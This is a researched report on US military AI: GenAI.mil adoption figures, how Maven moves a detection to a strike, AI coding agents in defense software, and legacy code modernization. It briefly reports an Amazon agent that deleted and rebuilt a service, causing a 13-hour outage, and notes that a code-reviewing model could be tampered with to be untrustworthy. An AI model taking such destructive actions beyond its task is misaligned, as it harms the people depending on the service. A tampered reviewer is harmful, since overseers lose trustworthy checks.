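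Growth then slowed. The total was almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and just over 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok arrived two months later. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* states that the later figure covers everyone who had used the platform since its launch. On September 24, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that figure to a senior official. It covers the whole platform, including Gemini. If the official was counting individual people, more people used GenAI.mil that week than had ever tried it by the end of August. That is possible, since ChatGPT is well known and may have drawn in new users, but the official may have been counting differently.

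### Evidence of benefit and error

Most of the evidence that GenAI.mil saves time comes from officials who promote it. Michael said a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time could now take five. Jacob Glassman, one of his deputies, told a conference about a short-handed team that wrote its report with GenAI.mil and called it "the best report we’ve written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He didn't name the report. He conceded that there may never be "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gain, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word.

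GenAI.mil's effect on the whole department is hard to measure, but an office could time the writing of 50 contract memos with the tool and 50 without it, then count the errors in each. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says his team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. However, the task force also builds tools on other platforms, so the agent may not have run on GenAI.mil, and the figure doesn't cover the quality of the work.

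There is even less public information about mistakes. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, published by the War Department in February, cited the platform's "100% uptime" as proof of its reliability, but that figure only means that the site had never gone down. The site reminds users to double-check everything it gives them. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, warned Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems "can be quite unreliable or fail" and that people may trust them too much. Training can help with that, but in June, when 1.5 million people had already used the platform, 50,000 had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list.

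The worst agent failures in Breaking Defense's account happened outside the military. In one, an Amazon agent reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting over, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent that only drafts memos can't cause a similar failure, so the case has little bearing on how most people use GenAI.mil today. It would become relevant if the Pentagon let these agents change records or run other software.

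### Rules for agents and plans for classified work

Agents on GenAI.mil have an authorization to operate at IL5. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said a framework with "clear operational boundaries" supports the authorization, but the statement doesn't list those boundaries. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the CDAO, said a test team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of tasks that use AI. All users must complete training on the rules of behavior, data security and spotting hallucinations, according to Olness, and a person is supposed to review an agent's draft before submitting it.

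Michael argued in June that the policies were clear and that the same rules apply to a web browser. Someone can expose sensitive data through a browser by typing it into the wrong site, but a browser doesn't combine five datasets into a new assessment or run a colleague's faulty instructions on every incoming bid. Rules for browsing don't cover either of those problems.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help with this, had filled three of its 10 positions in February 2026, according to a GAO report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council that lets different parts of the department share advice on AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work,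 including writing guidance for generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganizing.

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, although the agreements of May 2026 cover AI models on secret and more sensitive networks. Olness, a program manager, calls a classified counterpart "the next frontier". He proposes moving military standards onto SIPRNET, the secret network, and using Ask Sage to compare them with how equipment performs in battle, but this is not an announced plan. Michael has said that secret and top secret work needs a purpose-built cloud, cut off from other systems, so the Pentagon could not simply open the existing website to classified users.

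## The Maven Smart System in command and targeting

US commanders use the Maven Smart System (Maven), software built by Palantir, to follow a battle on a digital map, choose targets and assign weapons to them. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as transport.

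The name also refers to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that AI could search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took charge of the models that recognize objects, and its program kept the name Maven. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the licenses to Palantir's software and managed the software's text functions. A claim about "Maven" can therefore concern NGA's image models, Palantir's software, or both.

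### From a camera to a strike

The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieced it together from demonstrations, press reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. A truck-mounted missile launcher can illustrate how a target moves through the system.

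In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding into Maven, and the number has since grown. These include drone video, radar images, signals intelligence and documents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Whoever decides which feeds to connect also decides what users can see, so a launcher that no connected sensor covers won't appear on anyone's map.

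A computer-vision model, trained on labeled pictures to tell a launcher from a bus, then searches the images. When it finds a likely match, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas the military must not strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

Software narrows the choice most at this stage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. Analysts therefore look mostly at what the model has marked. They can reject a yellow box wrongly drawn around a bus, but if the model misses a launcher, nobody may ever look at that part of the image.

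The detection appears on a shared map that also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Users see only what their role and clearance allow, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

An analyst now reviews the box and is the first person to judge the object. If she agrees that it is a launcher, she can move it into the targeting workflow with a few clicks, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated in March 2026. Before anyone assigns a weapon, the staff must also determine whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is. Probasco lists both as separate steps in the Army exercises where soldiers and companies developed Maven.

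A recommendation algorithm then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses from the ranked list. If Maven's fuel figure for an aircraft is wrong, even a careful officer may make the wrong choice.

The request goes up the chain of command to a commander, who approves or refuses it. This is the most important human decision in the process. The commander relies on a label, map and ranking produced in earlier steps and shown on a screen, so a sound approval depends on how well those were checked. After the strike, sensors watch the site, analysts assess the damage, and Maven can store their findings.

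In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official distinguished between using software that generates targets for people to review and doing the targeting on the platform itself, which the official called "a big deal". Stanley's demonstration, which ran from detection to strike in one system, looked closer to targeting on the platform, but a demonstration can't establish how many people review a real strike or how long they take. A former senior official also told the outlet that viewers of the video would assume AI was running the war with Iran, and that it wasn't.

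### Reports that no person has checked

NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said his agency had adopted a template for products that are "100 percent machine-generated" and that no human hands have touched, according to Station HYPO. ExecutiveGov reports that he made the remark at the third annual Ash Carter Exchange and AI+ Expo. Some people have taken it to mean that machines now produce military intelligence on their own.

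Whitworth was talking about geospatial intelligence, which comes from satellite and aerial images, not about the language models in Palantir's software. He did not claim that anyone had launched a strike without human approval. But the template is a warning label for readers, who include the president and combatant commanders, and it means that a report on what is at a given location can reach a commander before any analyst has checked it. If the commander's staff used such a report to pick a target, they would be the first to check it for mistakes.

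He has also stressed how much human work goes into training the image models. "It takes humans to train the machine to ensure that it's right," he told The Cipher Brief. Training checks the model in general, but a well-trained model can still mislabel an individual truck. NGA feeds its detections into several platforms besides Palantir's, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, so other systems could receive the same wrong label.

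### The language models inside Maven

Language models were added to Maven years after the image models and are used for different tasks. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), a software layer that links Maven's users and data to whichever model handles a request.

Most of what outsiders know about the AIP tools comes from Palantir's own documents, which CSIS reviewed. With Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask questions about them, much as they do on GenAI.mil. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build, test and release small functions that run on a language model, without programming. A staff officer might build a function that picks out each unit's position and fuel from every incoming situation report. Maven also has a policy library that runs on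 a language model and helps staff work out which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

Sean Batir, who was NGA's chief technology officer for Maven until 2025, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Palantir gave a similar example in March 2026, in which an AIP agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

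In this kind of arrangement, the language model works from the image model's output. If the image model has marked 20 water trucks as missile launchers, the language model could produce a summary describing a missile unit on the move. An officer who reads only that summary won't see the pictures that would reveal the error.

CSIS reports that Claude was the model behind these tools until the Pentagon began replacing it. Press reports also describe the Pentagon using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, but they don't establish which tasks it did. Batir describes what language models can do in general. A well-known Palantir video from 2023, in which an analyst asks an assistant for battle plans, showed an imaginary scenario with features the company was still planning. The reports on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 mention only an unspecified Palantir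 system. Computer-vision models produce the yellow boxes, so a mistaken box is not evidence of a mistake by Claude.

CSIS also says the government may use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and test Maven's software. Neither the government nor its contractors have explicitly confirmed this. CSIS cites a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude "has a good use case on coding", and the description of Maven Logic, a tool that lets users build functions inside Maven. Both are weak evidence, because Michael was comparing the strengths of several companies' models, and building functions inside Maven is very different from editing its source code.

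The Pentagon wants agents to do more in Maven. Its Agent Network project is for "embedding AI agents into command-and-control systems like the Maven Smart System", according to a description quoted by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

### Users and owners

In May 2025, Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA's Maven across more than 35 military software tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Later figures are for Palantir's system. Senior Pentagon official James Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 22, and he linked the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The 2025 figure may include people who saw NGA's detections in some other program, so a growth rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

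Maven's uses now extend beyond targeting to supply chains, force readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a remark Croxton (2026) uses as a summary in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. As Maven replaces other systems, the military has fewer to fall back on.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest toward giving all its members access to Maven. Until October 1, 2026, its license covered only certain commands, which could use Maven only on SIPRNET, the military's network for secret information, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The new license covers all commands, including the reserves, on any network a Marine has permission to use. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training event. The Corps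 has also replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

In its message about the license, the Marine Corps describes Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" containing data and interfaces that the Pentagon owns (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Stanley had called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in March. These descriptions seem to conflict, because a customer that owned the software outright wouldn't normally need licenses for it. Most likely, the government owns the data, the interfaces and perhaps the installation, while Palantir owns the product. Either way, "contractor-operated" means that a company's staff keep a targeting system running.

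US allies are also buying Maven. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in charge of the alliance's military operations. Poland signed a contract on November 27, 2026, to use Maven in its own forces, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). The deal runs for five years and costs about $300 million, according to *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (Calea Europeană, 2026), citing Politico Europe. Facing protests over data security, Poland's defense minister promised that all access keys, servers and information would stay with the Polish armed forces. Poland will still depend on an American company for the software.

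### Did Maven become a program of record?

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change in a March 9, 2026, memo that set a deadline of September 30, the end of the fiscal year. He gave officials almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Administration and oversight were to move from NGA to the CDAO. Michael's research and engineering office was to take over authorizing Maven to run on military networks. The Army would manage the contracts.

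It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Eight days before it, Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had directed. In October, ExecutiveGov's *Justin Fanelli Details IT Modernization, Tech Pilot Strategy* called Project Dynamis a Marine Corps program of record. Dynamis delivers Maven to major commands, but it is a separate program. NGA's Maven has been a program of record since 2023, according to a Palantir press release, so loose references to Maven as a program of record are also unreliable evidence that the Pentagon met the deadline.

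The Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system.

Besides a budget line, program-of-record status would mainly bring Maven formal training and maintenance. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the Georgetown study, told DefenseScoop that the services don't take those tasks seriously until they see a program of record. She also worried that the status could slow Maven down, because she thinks the system grew so fast by having "very little structure". A former official was more critical of the speed and suspected that the system had many security flaws, but offered no test results.

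### How much faster is it?

The most famous claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war in Iraq that began in 2003. The claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the corps. Probasco published it in 2024, and CSIS cites it as the most striking public measure of Maven's benefits.

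The comparison is rougher than it sounds. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They were studying how the Army had managed to build Maven, and they did not report the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. Many interviewees had worked on the system and were proud of it. The comparison is also between an exercise with practice targets and a real war. It counts only the people in the cell, although at least 21 companies had contributed software and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers.

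A large saving is still believable because people moved information between systems by hand in the older process. But the study can't support a figure as exact as a hundredfold.

Army leaders also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth was saying by March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A recommendation is much easier to produce than a good decision. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions among them, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no time for a colleague to check it.

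CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. It gives no source for the pre-Maven figure. Tom's Hardware, citing SpaceNews, says Maven was "processing" 1,000 targets that day, which could include targets the military didn't strike. Terrill reports that Pentagon officials claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 in 38 days.

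According to these figures, the pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of about 340 a day over the whole period. One likely reason is that planners had prepared many of the opening targets before the war. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles, however quickly the software works. The totals can't be used to determine how many targets the same force would have hit without Maven, and all the totals with a known source come from the department that runs the system.

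### Errors and civilian harm

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no error rates. Stanley reasonably defends the image models on the grounds that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. Models don't get tired, but they can fail in other ways. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed, and that they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped.

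It is encouraging that trained users caught some of the problems, but they did so in exercises and development work, where they had engineers at hand and could stop without serious consequences. With 100,000 users, many of them new, a smaller proportion will recognize a failing model.

The strike totals from Iran come without counts of misidentified targets or civilian deaths, so they can't show whether Maven made the bombing more accurate, less accurate or simply faster. Even after a mistake was confirmed, investigators would have to trace its cause, which might be an old map, a wrong label, a bad summary or an officer's judgment. The Pentagon may already hold much of the evidence. Because Maven can store damage assessments as well as targets, investigators could compare what the model marked, what the analyst confirmed and what the weapon hit.

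## Coding assistants in software factories and weapon programs

Commanders rely on software that programmers keep changing, and some of those programmers now use AI models. A mistake in code can affect more people than a mistake in a chatbot's memo, because it reaches everyone who runs the program until somebody fixes it. The chance of catching a coding mistake early depends partly on how much work the model does before a person checks it.

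### From finishing a line to finishing a task

When the model has the least independence, a developer fixing the fictitious Air Operations Centers bug (the wrong fuel figure for a tanker aircraft) finds the faulty function herself. As she starts typing the correction, the model suggests the rest of the line. Its input includes the code around her cursor and often parts of other open files. She reads each suggestion while the problem is fresh and accepts or deletes it. A colleague then reviews the finished change, as before.

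She can also ask the model to correct the figure wherever it appears. The tool gives the model the files she names and any others it finds by searching the project. The model edits several of them, and the tool shows her a diff, which lists every line added or removed. She can still check every change, but she is now reading code she didn't write.

An agent takes the whole task and keeps editing and testing the code until the tests pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main version. The model's input may include test logs, documentation and code unrelated to fuel. The developer may not have watched the work, and may first see it as 300 changed lines, including tests the agent wrote. If the agent gets the tanker's fuel calculation wrong, its test may expect the wrong number, and the faulty code will pass.

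The Department of War's *Play*, a guide to AI agents for military software teams, divides this range into six levels. At level 0 the model only gives advice, at level 1 it drafts code that a person copies in, and at level 2 it proposes a diff with a test plan. At level 3 it can run commands in an isolated environment, and at level 4 it can open a pull request but not merge it. At level 5 it merges or releases code on its own, which the department does not recommend for most environments.

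The assistant's level of autonomy depends on the task, so a developer might accept only advice on a delicate rewrite and take diffs for routine tests an hour later. The product's name isn't a reliable guide to the level, because some editors can also run an agent in the background. A team that uses one needs the same review steps as for any other unattended agent.

For work above IL2, the lowest grade of cloud system, the department advises teams to stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their safeguards on the kind of data they handle. That advice probably applies to most of the code relevant here. Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, code with a specific military use counts as controlled unclassified information, which IL4 and IL5 systems are meant to handle. A team that followed the advice would let a model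 draft the tanker fix but not yet open the pull request.

### What the military has bought and tried

The best public sign that software factories use coding assistants is a warning in a Department of War guide that teams "are adopting faster than governance can keep pace". The guide is addressed to a coalition of nearly 50 factories, including Kessel Run, Platform One and the Army Software Factory. Because the department's own working group wrote the warning for its colleagues, some of these factories are very likely using coding models routinely. The warning doesn't identify the factories or programs involved, so it isn't evidence about any particular one.

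On February 19, 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the Army asked companies for AI coding tools that could serve tens of thousands of developers. They wanted both assistants inside a code editor and agents that carry out longer tasks from a command line. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reports that the tools had to qualify for IL5 and label the code they generated, and that the Pentagon wanted the option of running them on networks with no outside connection. Officials wrote that their developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to tools common in private companies, which suggests that any existing use depended on local arrangements.

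Companies had until March 6 to respond. On April 20 the Army canceled the whole request, according to a notice in Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), which gives no reason and names no replacement. The Pentagon may still be interested in such tools, since individual factories can buy their own and the AI office may have chosen another contract.

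The Air Force's personnel office had gone only as far as market research. In December 2025 it asked industry, with a two-week deadline, about "AI-assisted and fully autonomous coding practices" for writing new business applications and reworking old ones, according to the Department of the Air Force's *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025). Kessel Run's two-day AI session in June 2026 was a trial at most.

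The consultancy Deloitte lists Ask Sage and a government version of Claude as coding tools for the Army, and says Claude is already used to write and review code. The entry is undated and names no unit, so it is stronger evidence that these tools are available to the Army than that its programmers use them. It may also predate the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's products.

The 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil that Breaking Defense reported don't belong in this count, because making one doesn't change the source code of a military program. Breaking Defense did use "vibe-code" in its headline for how workers make them, a term for describing software in ordinary language and letting a model build it.

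Public evidence of AI coding is scarcest for weapon and targeting software. The government has not officially confirmed that AI agents write any of Maven's code. CSIS takes Michael's remarks on coding models, which also praised OpenAI's Codex, as a sign that the government is at least considering AI-written code. That is a fair inference, but the remarks don't show that Maven contains any.

None of the cases above is evidence of AI-written code in a fielded weapon. Contractors such as Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and Anduril write much of the code in US weapons. If one of them said that its engineers use AI, that would not show that AI wrote weapon code, because these companies also write payroll tools, simulations and test scripts. To show that a model was used on a missile's code, a source would have to identify the missile's software and describe what the model did to it.

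Records may improve because the Department of War now requires software programs to record which models and versions they used to write or test code. But the instruction exempts software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype could accumulate AI-written code for several years before the requirement applies, and by then its developers may struggle to determine which model wrote which code.

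### What happened in civilian companies

The most detailed evidence on a whole organization comes from a civilian company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year and set no limit on their spending on the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

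The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from other factors that were raising output across the company. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

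Even that number is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the most motivated may have improved for other reasons. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at roughly 14 and 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, which is plausible because developers' output kept rising for months after they adopted the tools.

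The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Code quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about level, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence about security, because developers are unlikely to reverse a change that appears to work, and a program with an exploitable flaw can work normally until someone attacks it.

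Other research on code quality is mixed. He et al. cite studies in which AI code increased complexity and rewriting, but also a controlled experiment in which later developers had no extra trouble maintaining it. The Department of War warns its teams about duplicated code. Duplication is a security risk because a flaw must be fixed in every copy, and an attacker can exploit any copy that was missed. None of these results includes the rate of security flaws per thousand lines, which a weapon program would most want to know.

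A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the work through to its release to users. It combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI, and compared developers who adopted the tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones.

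Much less of this increase reached users. The 180 percent increase in coding led to about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. The gap is even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which brought 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases, IT Brew reports.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps in between. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This means that if AI becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, producers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 percent, because they still need people for the rest of the job. They also found somewhat more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

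The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its benefits. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million code changes. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. Their data predate current agents, so the percentages are out of date, but the share of a software factory's code written by AI still doesn't show how much sooner users get the software.

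Releases matter most to military users. If an agent cuts the work on the tanker bug from two days to one, but the tests, security checks and transfer to the secret network take another three weeks, the crew gets the correct fuel figure only one day sooner. A factory with continuous authorization would gain more, because it spends less of its time waiting.

### Embedded and safety-critical code

Much weapon software is embedded, meaning it runs on a small computer inside a missile, radar or aircraft and controls hardware directly. The company that He and colleagues studied sells an online service written in languages such as Ruby and TypeScript. Its engineers can reverse a failed update for every customer, often within minutes, whereas a missile in storage may keep the same software for years.

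Code that passes every test on a developer's desktop can still fail on a weapon's hardware. For example, an agent might rewrite a function that adjusts a missile's fins. The function could return the right answers on the desktop but return each one a few milliseconds late on the missile's slower processor. The mistake would appear only in a laboratory with the real processor, or in flight. Agents improve their code by running tests repeatedly, so they get less feedback when each realistic test needs scarce equipment and a technician.

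The age of the code probably matters too. AI raised output at the customer-support company by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues see a parallel in an earlier trial, in which experienced open-source developers working on mature projects with the models of early 2025 were 19 percent slower with AI. They can't say whether age was the cause, since the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology. Many weapon programs have old code, unusual technology or both, so 12 percent is a safer planning figure for them than 44 percent, and even that comes from a company with unlimited tool budgets.

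Newer models may narrow the gap. Engineers in weapon programs also write software that isn't embedded, such as simulators, tools for analyzing flight data and programs that generate test cases. This software is more like what civilian companies write, and a mistake in it usually has to get past another check before it affects a weapon. That makes it a sensible place to start using coding assistants, although a faulty simulator can allow faulty flight code to pass testing.

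Weapon programs also gain less from writing code faster, because their schedules depend largely on the hardware. The case for using AI in embedded code depends more on whether it can make the code safer.

### Using models to find and repair flaws

Human reviewers mostly read recent changes, but a model can also search the rest of the program, including code that nobody has opened in ten years, and repeat the search with every release. CSIS suggests that agents could improve Maven's security in this way. Officials appear interested enough in the prospect to have talked with Anthropic about Mythos during their dispute with the company.

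The Department of War describes several such jobs in its guide. One agent reviews code for defects, another looks for vulnerabilities, and a third creates hostile inputs to break the program. A separate "validator" checks other agents' output before a person sees it. In the guide's example, an agent proposes tests for a new module. The validator looks for passwords or network addresses in the tests, checks the claims about how much code they cover, and marks one test as outside the assignment. The developer then decides what to use.

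A flaw is often easier to confirm than to repair. If the model reports that a certain message crashes a radar's software, an engineer can check by sending that message to a test copy. To trust the repair, she has to know that it stops the crash, doesn't disrupt the radar's other functions and doesn't introduce a new vulnerability. Because the repair is an AI-written change to security-critical code, the September instruction also requires a person to approve it. A model that finds 500 real flaws in a month therefore creates a lot of worthwhile work for reviewers.

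The customer-support company offers some evidence on AI reviewers in ordinary use. The share of its pull requests given an AI review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while reversals stayed level. The AI reviewers may well have caught many ordinary mistakes, but people still reviewed most changes, and He and colleagues had no record of the defects that both human and AI reviewers missed. They also note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

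Having the same model write and review a weapon program's code would be risky. If the model wrongly treats a sensor's altitude readings as feet when it writes the code, it may make the same mistake when it reviews it. A different model might catch the error, as might a conventional analysis tool or an engineer with the sensor's manual. Someone could also tamper with the reviewing model to make it deliberately untrustworthy, and the danger depends on how they might do it.

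### More code for each reviewer

At the customer-support company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The typical request had also become longer, so the amount of changed code per reviewer probably more than tripled.

People coped by reviewing only 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment held at around half. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. Some changes need no comment, but this pattern looks more like a limit on attention than a sudden improvement in the code.

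He and colleagues also found that AI-written requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other requests of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, reports that agents' requests merged faster on average than those of human developers. The results may differ because people tend to give agents small, well-defined jobs, and the company study adjusted for size. In both studies, AI-written requests generally drew more comments, so reviewers don't always approve them without scrutiny.

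*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A cautious project would want the opposite, since newcomers are less likely to notice when a model's code rests on a mistake about how the program works.

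*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder problem across 224 organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it. A software factory with this problem could look at its heaviest AI users before changing the rules for everyone.

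Military software factories have less freedom to reduce human review. The Department of War requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for security or safety, and it tells teams to treat all AI-written code as "unverified input". Other AI-generated changes must go through the same or similar review as human-written code. Someone still has to decide which changes are critical, which isn't always obvious. A function in a shared library that converts gallons of fuel to pounds may look like routine arithmetic, even though a tanker display depends on it.

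Under the rules, developers remain "fully accountable" for AI-written code, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes as a hint that they could be held personally responsible if something goes wrong. The department's earlier guide assigns accountability to whoever reviews and approves the work. For contractors' code, it traces responsibility through the government's contracting officers, program managers and technical leads. Accountability gives all of these people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time to read code.

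The same guide warns that when reviewers can't keep up, having a human in the loop becomes "compliance theater", and it recommends that teams track the amount of code per reviewer. If the ratio climbs too high, a factory can train more reviewers, use other tools to sort the changes by risk, or have its agents write less code. The department cautions that skill at reviewing people's code may not carry over to code written by a model, and recommends written criteria for all reviewers, including senior engineers.

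## Translating old military code with AI

AI models can also rewrite an entire old program in a newer language. The Pentagon funds research on this because much of its software is decades old and written in languages that few programmers now know or that make software easy to attack.

### Why rewrite software that works?

GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement from a list of 69. One is a 60-year-old Pentagon system that manages defense contracts. It uses an outdated programming language, and the department had no plan to modernize it. GAO withheld the system's name for security reasons and doesn't give the size of its code. Its oldest hardware was two years old, so the Pentagon has kept buying new computers to run it.

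Two tax systems on the same list, aged 59 and 51, run on COBOL, a business language, and assembly code, which is specific to one kind of processor. GAO found that fewer and fewer people have these skills and agencies may have to pay extra to hire them. Some older weapons also use JOVIAL, a military language from around 1960, or Ada, which the Pentagon commissioned in the 1970s. GAO's evidence doesn't cover JOVIAL or Ada, but a shortage is at least as likely for JOVIAL because it had few users outside the military.

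C programs are prone to memory errors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2024), which funds high-risk military research, says the Pentagon's long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C. Dan Wallach, a DARPA program manager, gives an example in a conference talk, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). A C program sets aside eight bytes of memory for a password, close to a flag that records whether the password was correct. C doesn't check that the user's input fits, so a long input can overwrite the flag and let in someone who doesn't know the password. Wallach attributes roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software, such as Windows and Chrome, to memory errors.

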